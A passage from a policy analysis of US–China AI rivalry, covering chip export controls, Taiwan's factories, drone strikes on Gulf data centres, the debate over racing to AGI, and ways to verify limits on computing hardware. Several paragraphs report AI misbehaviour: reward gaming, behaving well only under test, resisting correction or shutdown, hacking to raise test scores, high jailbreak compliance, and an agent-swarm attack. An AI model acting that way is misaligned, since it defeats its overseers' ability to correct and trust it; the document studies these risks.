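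Japan's experience shows how such limits could affect chip production. China tightened controls on exports to Japan in January 2026, after Japan's prime minister suggested that an attack on Taiwan could bring in Japanese forces. By October, Japanese officials and traders were warning that a shortage of yttrium could disrupt chip production within months, according to EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026). Chip factories use yttrium in coatings that protect their equipment.

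The 2025 dispute ended in a truce partly because each side could do the other serious economic harm. That restraint may not last, because each country is now trying to do without the other's supplies, and a country that succeeds will have less to lose in the next dispute.

### Do the controls make anyone safer?

Supporters of chip controls argue that a longer American lead would give American developers time to test their systems. They also argue that if China were far behind, it would have less hope of winning and so less reason to take risks.

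The controls seem to have lengthened America's lead. AsiaOne says they have helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, though Chinese companies are finding ways to narrow the gap. In 2025 an American official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. In August that year, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips.

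Losing access to rented chips could delay Chinese companies further. Unnamed sources told *The Business Times* in November 2026 that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost that access entirely. At the rate METR has measured, the length of the tasks that leading models can handle would grow about tenfold in a year. Moonshot has an interest in discouraging new controls, but its estimate is consistent with China's shortage of chips.

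A longer lead makes the world safer only if American companies use it to be careful. The controls do not slow down their American competitors, so OpenAI would have little more time to test a model if Moonshot fell a year behind but Anthropic stayed a month or two away.

Critics argue that the controls push China to make its own chips. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading AI chips in 2026. In December 2026, according to TechNode, DeepSeek said that Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips were already handling a substantial share of the live traffic for one of its models. Running a model is easier than training one, so this does not show that Huawei has caught up with Nvidia. China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls began in 2022, but the controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy Huawei's chips even when Nvidia's were better.

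The controls could also give China a motive for preventive war if its leaders came to see them as an attempt to hold their country back permanently. The loss of oil helped push Japan into war in 1941, which is a worrying but imperfect parallel. Japan's navy could not have sailed for long without oil, while China's armed forces can operate without Nvidia's best chips.

### Do Taiwan's factories protect it?

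Some people in Taiwan call its chip industry a "silicon shield". They argue that China will not invade because it would lose access to the chips, and that the United States would defend Taiwan to keep its own access.

A war would be extremely costly for everyone. Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 how much output would be lost in the first year of a war over Taiwan, or of a Chinese blockade without one:

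| | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 40% | 12% |
| China | 17% | 9% |
| United States | 7% | 3% |
| World | 10% | 5% |

A war would cost the world an estimated $10 trillion, including losses from sanctions, damaged trade and falling markets. In 2021, Boston Consulting Group and the American chip industry's trade association estimated more narrowly that a year without Taiwan's contract factories would cost electronics companies almost $500 billion in revenue. Replacing the factories would take at least three years and $350 billion.

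The estimates give China good reason to avoid a war, but chips are only part of that reason. China would lose a large share of its foreign trade even if TSMC did not exist. China's claim to Taiwan is also much older than the chip industry. China shelled islands held by Taiwan in the 1950s, decades before TSMC opened in 1987. Leaders who consider Taiwan part of their country might accept a deep recession to take it, as Russia's leaders accepted sanctions when they invaded Ukraine.

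American controls have also weakened the shield. TSMC can no longer freely make the most advanced AI chips for Chinese companies, so China depends less on its factories for the chips that matter most in a race for AGI, and has less reason to keep them running. China still buys many other Taiwanese chips for phones, cars and machinery, and losing them would do it serious harm.

### Could the factories make Taiwan a target?

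China could not simply seize the factories and use them. In 2022 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said that an invasion would stop them operating, because they rely on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. Many of TSMC's engineers might also leave or refuse to work. In 2021 the American scholars Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy the factories itself if China invaded. It seems doubtful that China wants the factories badly enough for this threat to deter it.

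Destroying or isolating the factories makes more sense as a way to hold back the United States. Suppose the United States adds 100 units of AI computing power a year, 90 of them using Taiwanese chips, while China adds 15, 5 of them using Taiwanese chips. If production in Taiwan stopped, each country would add 10, so the United States would lose its advantage in new computing power even if China made no extra chips.

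The United States would still have its existing data centres, so its lead would shrink only gradually. China would also have to accept the economic damage in Bloomberg's estimate and the risk of a nuclear war. That is a great deal to accept in order to slow a rival's AI, unless China's leaders believe the rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. The attack would then be preventive, and the same doubts about its lasting effect would apply.

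A blockade would let China cut off Taiwan's chip exports without destroying the factories. Taiwan imports nearly all its energy, and its chip factories need a steady supply of electricity. Natural gas provides almost half of the island's electricity, and Taiwan has normally kept only enough gas for about 11 days. China could begin by inspecting ships, which would raise insurance costs and delay deliveries, and tighten the blockade if nobody intervened. It could also offer to let chips through in return for concessions. But the American navy might escort ships to the island, and a collision or a shot between American and Chinese ships could start a war that both countries wanted to avoid.

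Chips would probably not be the main reason for a Chinese attack on Taiwan, but they could affect its timing. They also make American involvement more likely, because the United States would be defending its own supply of computing power as well as Taiwan.

### Moving production elsewhere

TSMC began making advanced chips in Arizona at the end of 2024. In 2025 it raised its planned investment in the US to $165 billion, and it expects to make about 30% of its most advanced chips in Arizona once all the factories there are running. But production has been slow to move. The Arizona plant made its first silicon for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips in October 2025, but it still had to be sent to Taiwan for the final step, joining it to fast memory. Taiwan also wants to keep its newest manufacturing methods on the island for longer.

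By the early 2030s, a blockade would probably do less damage to the American AI industry. This should make an attack on the factories less attractive, but it could also make the United States less willing to defend Taiwan. If China's leaders thought the United States would no longer fight for the island, they might be more willing to invade.

The years before then could be the most dangerous. China will be most able to hurt the American AI industry through Taiwan while most production remains there, so it would have a reason to act early if it ever meant to do so. But it is also building up its forces and its own chip industry, which gives it a reason to wait. Moving production is worthwhile because it would reduce the damage from a war or an earthquake, but it will not settle the dispute over Taiwan.

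### Data centres under fire

Armed forces have attacked data centres in at least two recent wars. Microsoft reported that Russia targeted a Ukrainian government data centre with a cruise missile early in its 2022 invasion. Ukraine's parliament had changed the law just before the war to let the government store its data abroad. Officials quickly moved copies to other European countries, and the government kept working.

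Iran did much more damage in 2026. The day after the United States and Israel began their strikes, Iran sent swarms of drones against American-owned data centres in the Gulf. The drones damaged Amazon Web Services sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain, which were still mostly offline more than six months later, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

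Amazon could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its zones in the Emirates, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). Some customers lost data permanently, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Amazon normally protects against this by dividing each region into zones, so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others running. This protection is limited when an attack destroys several facilities in the same region, according to CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*.

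Using several zones protects less well against attack than against accidents, because an enemy that can reach one zone can probably reach the others on the same night. If each of three zones has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, all three will fail in the same month only once in a million months, but that assumes the failures are independent. Copies in another region are much safer, though moving large amounts of data takes time and some countries require companies to keep it within their borders.

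The attacks show that cheap weapons can put a data centre out of use for months. A drone of the kind Iran makes costs tens of thousands of dollars, while a large data centre costs billions. But the attacks do not show that a country would start a war over AI. Iran was already at war with the United States, the data centres were valuable American property within range, and there is no public evidence that Iran was trying to slow work on AGI.

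The strikes have also complicated the Emirates' plans to become a centre for AI. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of the planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, but by September it had not signed a lease. The Emirates were considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Supporters of MAIM would treat a large underground site as a possible bid for dominance. But the Emirates have an obvious reason to build one that is unrelated to AGI, which is to protect it from strikes, and a rival could easily misread their intent.

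The United States and China are much harder targets, because most of their large data centres are far from enemy launchers and both countries can retaliate with nuclear weapons. American companies' data centres in the Gulf or South-East Asia are easier to reach. If these companies put more of their computing power there, a regional war could damage the American AI industry even if no great power had planned it.

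### Wars involving lesser powers

In an August 2026 paper, Kempkey and colleagues examine whether wars between lesser powers, or between a lesser power and a great one, make war between great powers more likely. One way this could happen is directly, when two great powers back opposite sides. To estimate this risk, they multiply how often lesser wars happen by how often great powers join opposite sides, how often that leads to dangerous escalation, and how often leaders fail to contain it.

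Kempkey and colleagues put no numbers into the formula, but an example shows that leaders' ability to contain crises matters most. Suppose there are 20 lesser wars in a decade, great powers back opposite sides in five, and one of those five escalates dangerously. If leaders contain 95% of such crises, the expected number of great-power wars is 0.05. If AI left leaders with less time and worse information, and they contained only 90%, the expected number would double to 0.1. A drop of five percentage points in the share of crises contained can therefore matter as much as a doubling in the number of lesser wars.

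A less direct route is through the weapons that such wars help develop. In Ukraine, both sides have improved AI targeting and drones in conditions that no test range can copy. One Ukrainian system scans drone footage and marks about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Russia's Lancet attack drones carry small Nvidia computers that help them recognise targets, so limits on the most powerful chips do little to keep AI off the battlefield. China supplies an estimated 80% of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and the two countries exchange lessons from the war in Ukraine with Iran and North Korea. Other armed forces have responded by spending more on autonomous weapons.

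Kempkey and colleagues are nearly certain that lesser wars speed up the development and spread of military AI, and think these wars are likely to intensify arms races. They are much less sure that this raises the risk of great-power war, calling the increase "plausible but uncertain and possibly modest". Cheap drones have inflicted ruinous losses on massed tank attacks in Ukraine, which helps defenders and could make war less tempting. Some of the new military spending might also have happened without the war in Ukraine.

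That caution is justified, especially for a race to AGI, because a country can build better drones without AGI, and its army can learn from Ukraine without training a larger model. In Asia, the direct route may be the more serious one. Kempkey and colleagues consider the South China Sea the most acute case, because Chinese pressure on Philippine ships near a disputed reef could bring in the United States, which has a treaty to defend the Philippines.

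## Would a clear lead for one country make the world safer?

A country far ahead of its rivals could slow down to make its AI safe without being overtaken. But it would have to choose to do so, and its rivals would have to let it keep the lead. America's current lead of some months is too short to allow much of a slowdown, and trying to lengthen it could alarm China.

### The case for staying ahead

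Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give a decisive economic and military advantage. He also thinks that nobody yet knows how to control systems much smarter than people, and that failure could be catastrophic. He therefore argues that the United States needs a large enough lead to give up some of it for safety. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he writes that it could "cash in" parts of a healthy lead, for example by doing extra safety work while AI was rapidly improving itself. He thinks a lead of a year or two would allow this, but not a lead of a month or two. He adds that the United States could also use its lead to press other countries to join an international safety regime.

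Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes a similar case but describes a contest with no end point. It argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. They would have to stop chip smuggling, keep Chinese companies out of foreign data centres and block "distillation attacks", in which Chinese laboratories use thousands of fake accounts to collect an American model's answers and train their own models on them.

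Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always needed many people to watch and punish the rest, and that AI could do that work instead. It also argues that if American and Chinese laboratories were evenly matched, companies would rush their releases and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It expects safety talks with China to go best while the United States is well ahead.

These policies would hurt Anthropic's foreign competitors, so the company has an obvious interest in them. But the safety argument has independent support from the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the winner is likely to be reckless whenever the top two teams are close and know it.

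In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer. The attack on Hugging Face had also convinced him that a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that companies let in outside evaluators, and that democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress and then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

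Amodei still wants the United States to stay ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that, according to his essay, democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If they slowed by more, Chinese projects could overtake them and might then dominate them militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei adds that a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

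### How much time a lead would buy

Under Amodei's rule, the size of a country's lead limits how much extra time it can gain for safety work. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and halves its pace, while China continues at full speed. After a year, the United States has made six months of progress and China has made twelve, so they are level. The United States has gained six extra months for safety work. With an 18-month lead, it could go at half speed for three years and gain 18 months.

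Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic estimated in May that American models were at least several months ahead, which is probably not enough to allow a delay that long. A lead of 12 to 24 months would be enough, but the United States would have to use up all of it.

The example may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that China's pace does not depend on America's. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories keep up partly by copying American models. If so, they would have less to copy when the Americans slowed down, and the more they depend on copying, the less of their lead the Americans would lose. If China's pace fell to three-quarters of normal, the six-month lead would last two years and provide a year of extra time. Amodei accepts the converse, that a leading company speeds up the whole field.

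No single American company can use the country's lead over China to slow down, because its American rivals are closer to it than China is. Amodei's plan for democracies to agree on a pace is meant to solve this, but he admits that some kinds of cooperation between companies would be legally difficult without the government's help. The government has shown little interest in using the lead this way. House Speaker Mike Johnson responded to the debate by saying that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*.

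Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous but does not want the industry to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. An agreed slowdown might leave the company in the lead, which gives its competitors reason to be suspicious even if the proposal is good.

### The case for getting there quickly

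Sarah Kreps, in Kreps and colleagues, argues for reaching AGI quickly, for a reason that has little to do with which country leads. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply unsure of each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A shorter wait for AGI would leave less time for such crises. Afterwards, AGI might help leaders forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, so that they misread each other less often.

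Kreps assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, but Miles Brundage, in the same collection, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The closer AGI is, the less there is to gain from hurrying. Halving a 20-year wait removes ten years of uncertainty, while cutting a three-year wait to two removes one year of uncertainty and a third of the time left for safety work.

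Her historical example also raises a difficulty, because the Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis came after both sides had the bomb. Having the bomb did not end their uncertainty about each other, as the supposed missile gap showed. Two countries with AGI could be just as unsure whose system was better.

Kreps wants development to be open as well as fast, with enough published test results and visible computing power for governments to follow each other's progress. She concedes that a country could lose ground if it opened up while its rival stayed secretive, and that China might prefer secrecy. Competition makes secrecy more tempting, so her case for openness is more convincing than her case for speed, and countries could become more open without hurrying.

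### Why winning might defeat its purpose

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, accepts the main assumptions behind a race but argues that they make racing a mistake. These assumptions are that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. The paper argues that three dangers follow from these assumptions.

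A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the project before it is complete. The United States could avoid an attack if the rival did not understand the stakes, could not see how far the project had got, or thought it might win the race itself. Katzke and Futerman find none of these reassuring. If rivals do not understand the stakes, the United States has nobody to race against. A project that needs enormous data centres would be very hard to hide. If the rival thinks it can win, the race must be so close that nobody has time for safety.

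The winner might also lose control of its AI. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would be equally dangerous to its owner. It would probably have to improve very fast to outpace rivals, which would leave its developers little time to check whether control methods that worked on weaker systems still worked.

Even if the winner kept control of the system, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. They might be a company's executives, the head of the project or part of the security services. An American victory might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect, because a coup would become much easier and a hurried, secret project would give the public little chance to set limits.

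Each assumption supports a different part of the argument:

| If this assumption is false | What fails | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The first superintelligence brings a decisive advantage | The rival's main motive to attack, and the main reason to race | Accidents and misuse |
| Its abilities arrive in a sudden leap | The claim that control is especially likely to fail, and probably the decisive advantage | A slower contest in which a lead may still be useful |
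| Rivals understand the stakes | The danger of war, for as long as they do not | Loss of control and concentrated power |
| Governments are rational and put survival first | The claim that they would hold back if they trusted each other | All three dangers |
| A large project is hard to hide | Much of the danger of war, and much of the hope of checking an agreement | Loss of control and concentrated power |
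| Control of superintelligence is uncertain | The danger of losing control | War and concentrated power |

James Fearon and others who doubt that AGI would bring a decisive advantage can reject both the case for racing and the argument of *The Manhattan Trap*, because both assume that it would. The paper's argument is also weaker against Anthropic's position than against Aschenbrenner's, because Anthropic wants a lasting lead in a long contest. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence.

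Katzke and Futerman's argument about war is their weakest, because a rival that attacked before the superintelligence was ready would still face nuclear retaliation. They reply that the rival might expect a limited attack not to escalate.

If racing is as dangerous as they believe, countries would need only a little trust to hold back. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A country should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. But this threshold depends heavily on the value of winning. If racing alone were worth 9 points instead of 2, the country would need to be more than 50% sure. Aschenbrenner and his critics disagree mainly about that value.

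### Losing the race, or losing control

Rendall and colleagues warn that a country that races could lose to its rival, provoke a war, or lose control of its AI. *Against racing to AGI*, by two of the same three authors, argues that racing increases the risk of catastrophe, that the winner might not be able to dominate the losers, and that cooperation could bring most of the same benefits at much less risk.

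People who want the United States to race give too little attention to the possibility of losing. American officials who believe the winner takes everything should be slow to start a race that China might win, especially if China is not yet racing.

Rendall and colleagues also write that for Aschenbrenner's plan to work, the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack. It would then have to frighten China into accepting its safety rules, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unbearable losses. It would also have to care about safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration. The September accord with AI companies, which provides for outside evaluators, is a modest sign that the administration does care.

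A lead would help prevent a loss of control only if developers used the time to solve a hard technical problem. They train AI partly by rewarding it for results, which does not show them what goals it has learned. A system may find ways to earn the reward that nobody intended, or behave well only when it can tell that people are testing it. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a capable system might resist being corrected or switched off. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

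Amodei is optimistic about what researchers could do with more time. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. Today's models do both, so researchers can study these behaviors directly. That is a good reason to expect some progress from an extra year, but nobody knows how much.

Some safety work does not require a lead. Rendall and colleagues recommend that countries share methods for making AI safe, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States would not benefit if China lost control of its AI.

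### What rivals notice and what they steal

If China's leaders think superintelligence is science fiction, the United States might be able to pull ahead without provoking them. Rendall and colleagues accept that such disbelief could make a preventive war less likely. *The Manhattan Trap* dismisses this case because a rival that does not see the stakes is not racing. That dismissal is too quick, because a government might want to finish before its rival recognized the stakes.

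Talking constantly about dominance is a poor way to do that. Deogin (2024), in *Against Aschenbrenner*, argues that Aschenbrenner's account makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. Amodei's essay proposed a slowdown, but it also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chip-making equipment, and China's commerce ministry responded with hostility, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that people in China's technology and policy circles were sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it outright. China might receive an American plan better if it combined the slowdown with fewer restrictions, though this would also shorten the American lead.

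Theft could erase the lead. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that American laboratories were handing the secrets of AGI to China "on a silver platter". Katzke and Futerman argue that China can keep up if it can steal American models, but that preventing theft would give it more reason to attack. Strict security rules may also drive away talented researchers, and a project confined to a few guarded sites is easier to destroy.

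A leading country may provoke less fear if rivals can steal some of its models. A rival with too few chips to run many copies of a stolen model would still be behind, but perhaps not far enough behind to panic. However, such theft would also leave the leader less time for safety work.

### If the rival is less careful

If the United States slowed down, a less careful country might take the lead. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. An American government centre found that, when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

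This is good evidence that Chinese models were easier to misuse. It is much weaker evidence of which country is more likely to lose control of its AI, because a model that refuses every criminal's request can still break into other people's computers to improve its test score.

*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example of how fear of a rival can outweigh fear of an accident. Suppose the United States thinks that its own superintelligence would have a 10% chance of escaping control and threatening human survival. It also thinks that if it holds back, China has a 20% chance of building one. Because the United States considers Chinese domination as bad as human extinction, it chooses the 10% risk and builds the superintelligence.

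The result reverses if the United States considers Chinese domination only a third as bad as extinction and thinks that a Chinese superintelligence would also have a 10% chance of escaping. Holding back is then as bad as an 8% risk of extinction, so the United States should wait. Even under the original assumptions, it should wait if it can reduce the chance of China building superintelligence from 20% to below 10%.

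When discussing the fear that the first atomic test might destroy the Earth's atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take a chance of ending humanity. Few governments would agree, but a government can hold a less extreme view and still decide that losing a race is better than a serious risk of extinction.

### Is a narrow lead the worst kind?

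Anthropic and *The Manhattan Trap* agree that a very close race is bad for safety. If the gap widens, Anthropic expects the leader to have room for caution and more influence over China, whereas *The Manhattan Trap* predicts that China will become desperate.

Both views could be right, depending on the size of the lead. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a hostile laggard takes risks when it is fairly close to the leader, but not when it has little capability. Lengthening the American lead from several months to two years could therefore make the race more dangerous before it became safer, because China would see its chances shrinking while it could still act. Bauschard likewise argues that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like "a closing window".

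A clear American lead would end the danger only if China accepted second place. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not agree to a deal that keeps it permanently behind. A lead may give the United States bargaining power, but using that power would require offering China something better than staying in second place.

### What each side would have to show

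Supporters of a long lead have to show that the leader would use it to slow down. Suppose a two-year lead would cut the risk of losing control from 20% to 10% if the United States used it to work on safety, and would have no effect otherwise. If there is a 30% chance that the United States would use the lead this way, it reduces the risk by three percentage points on average. Pursuing the lead is then worthwhile only if doing so adds less than three points to the risk of an equally terrible war. If the United States were certain to use the lead this way, the limit would be ten points.

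A binding commitment to slow down could therefore matter more than extending a lead by several months. The companies' record is not encouraging, since Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards were not ready, and OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack was short. Amodei now proposes a law that would include limits on how fast AI can improve itself, which would be stronger evidence that companies will slow down than another promise.

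Opponents of racing have to show that restraint would not just change who wins. Chinese companies want to build AGI and are only months behind, so they could catch up within a year if the United States stopped alone. Opponents can point out that China's government has no visible crash programme, but they still need either an agreement that China would keep or good evidence that Chinese companies would slow down once they had less to copy.

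The case for the United States keeping its existing lead in computing power is stronger than the case for a sprint. The country can keep much of that lead without training the next model any faster. A sprint would immediately use up time for safety work, and the winner might not use the lead it gained or be able to keep it.

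## Can rivals agree on limits that they can check?

Rivals could probably check a limit on very large data centres, but not yet a limit on what AI models can do or how armies use them. The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. As of early December 2026, neither has accepted any limit on the AI it builds.

### Why AI is hard to control by treaty

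Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, use two questions to judge whether states can control a technology by treaty. The first is whether outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and the second is how many unrelated secrets inspectors would learn while checking.

Bombers look different from airliners, so countries can count each other's bombers from a distance. Civilian and military nuclear technology are harder to tell apart because the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. Many governments have let them in because inspecting a nuclear power station reveals little about a country's tanks or its other industries.

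AI does badly on both tests. A model that plans deliveries for a supermarket might also plan supplies for an army. To find out which it was doing, an inspector might have to see the code, the training data and the customer's records, which companies and armed forces most want to keep secret. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control, and they expect AI to move other weapons into it. For example, a warship without a crew needs no cabins or life-support systems, so it could pass for an automated cargo ship.

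They therefore reject the popular idea of an agency that would inspect AI as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear plants. Their argument is strong for models but weaker for hardware. They write that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that need rare materials or specialised factories, but the most advanced chips depend on a single Dutch supplier and on factories in Taiwan. Inspectors could also count the chips in a data centre without reading anyone's code.

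### A cartel to label military AI

Vaynman and Volpe would rather keep AI-enabled weapons recognisable than try to limit AI itself, and they take encouragement from the history of rockets. In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s both had moved their missiles into hardened underground silos to protect them, and launched their space rockets from above ground. The move also let outsiders easily tell the two apart.

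Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel, a small group of leading states and companies that would deliberately make similar choices for AI. Its members' military systems would carry a digital watermark, run on special chips or isolated networks, and keep a record of their reasoning that people could follow. Members would audit each other's systems and refuse to supply military AI to countries that ignored the rules. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group similarly restrict nuclear exports to outsiders, and they kept sensitive technology from India until 2008.

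Companies might join because staying out would cost them money. Governments are large customers for AI and could choose to buy only from members. American chemical companies took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

A watermark can identify a military system, but a missing watermark does not show that a system is civilian, because a state that wanted to cheat would leave it off. Auditors can only check systems they know about. The cartel would also do little to prevent accidents with civilian AI, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

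Vaynman and Volpe admit that their plan would work only if being first to AGI did not let a state eliminate its rivals, cheating brought only a small or brief advantage, and the rules did not expose companies' secrets. The cartel would therefore be least likely to work if AGI brought a decisive advantage, which is also when a race would be most dangerous.

### Ways to check the hardware

Limits on computing power would be easier to check, because the largest AI projects need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., RAND, 2025) concluded that states could eventually verify rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips, but that some of the technology still had to be built or tested against determined cheats.

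Counting chips would be the natural place to start. A register would track each advanced chip from the factory to a data centre, and inspectors would pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If 1% of the registered chips were missing, checking 300 would give inspectors a 95% chance of discovering the loss. Smaller diversions are harder to catch. DeepSeek trained a leading model on about 2,000 chips. If that many were missing from a register of a million, or 0.2%, inspectors would have to check about 1,500 to have the same chance of finding out. They would also miss chips that were never registered, such as those already smuggled or made in a secret factory. Manufacturers already record what they sell, so governments could start registering new chips fairly quickly, but tracing the millions already in use would take much longer.

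Satellites can spot a large data centre while it is still under construction, from its cooling equipment and power lines. Epoch AI already uses satellite images and public records to track the largest sites. With their servers and cooling, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. But 2,000 chips draw only about 3 megawatts, so a government could hide them in an ordinary factory. Satellite images also cannot show what the chips are computing.

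Chips could carry devices that report their location. A trusted server sends a chip a request that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. By December 2025, Nvidia had built optional software for locating its chips. The software cannot locate a chip that its owner has disconnected from the internet, though the loss of contact would itself be a warning.

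Other devices would limit what a chip can do. RAND researchers described two designs in 2024. In one, a chip stops after a set amount of work unless its owner gets a new licence. In the other, a chip can exchange data at high speed with only a fixed number of other chips, too few to train a large model. These designs are further from use, because a state that holds the chips can try to disable the limits, and most existing chips don't have them. China also has reason to distrust any such device in an American chip. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. Both countries would therefore have to be able to examine the design.

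Inspectors at a data centre could compare the chips with the register, attach their own monitors and interview staff. They would be more likely than a satellite to discover a forbidden project, but they could miss someone carrying out a copy of a model on a small drive, and they would see only the sites a government opened to them. Nuclear inspectors have decades of experience, but nobody has similar experience inspecting AI. The closest equivalent is the access American companies have given outside evaluators such as METR, but admitting inspectors who answered to a rival government would be a much larger step.

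Finally, a company could account for how it had used its computing power. If a data centre with 10,000 chips had records for only 270,000 of the 300,000 chip-days available in a month, the missing time could have run 1,000 chips on a secret project all month. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to test whether the records are true. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would repeat a small part of the declared training to see whether it produced the same result.

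Cloud companies already measure use to bill customers, but researchers have tested methods like Shavit's only on fairly small models. A developer might also claim that its chips were answering customers' questions when they were producing answers to train the next model, and the two jobs look much alike in the records.

These methods work better together. If a secret project had a 50% chance of evading each of three methods, and those chances were independent, it would have only a 12.5% chance of evading all three. In practice the chances would not be fully independent, because a government that had hidden a site from satellites would probably also have stocked it with unregistered chips and kept inspectors away. But the project would still need engineers, and one of them might disclose it.

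### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings, a think tank in Washington, calls the meeting a mismatch because the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Six months later, Biden and Xi made a statement on nuclear weapons in Lima. The Geneva talks lapsed when the American government changed, and in July 2026 Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* described the Lima statement as still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

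Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks. Expectations were low. An analyst quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* thought the first meeting might settle basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model.

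Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the talks in September, a few days before Xi's visit to Washington. The US side proposed a system of alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). China's state news agency called the talks "candid, in-depth and constructive" (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

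At the summit that followed, the two governments committed to holding a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next session in November, and to setting up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets their separate statements side by side. The wording is almost the same, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government wrote "AI". Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises.

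The White House did not say what would count as an incident. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese bank but took nothing, China might expect a call, while American officials might see no reason to make one. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

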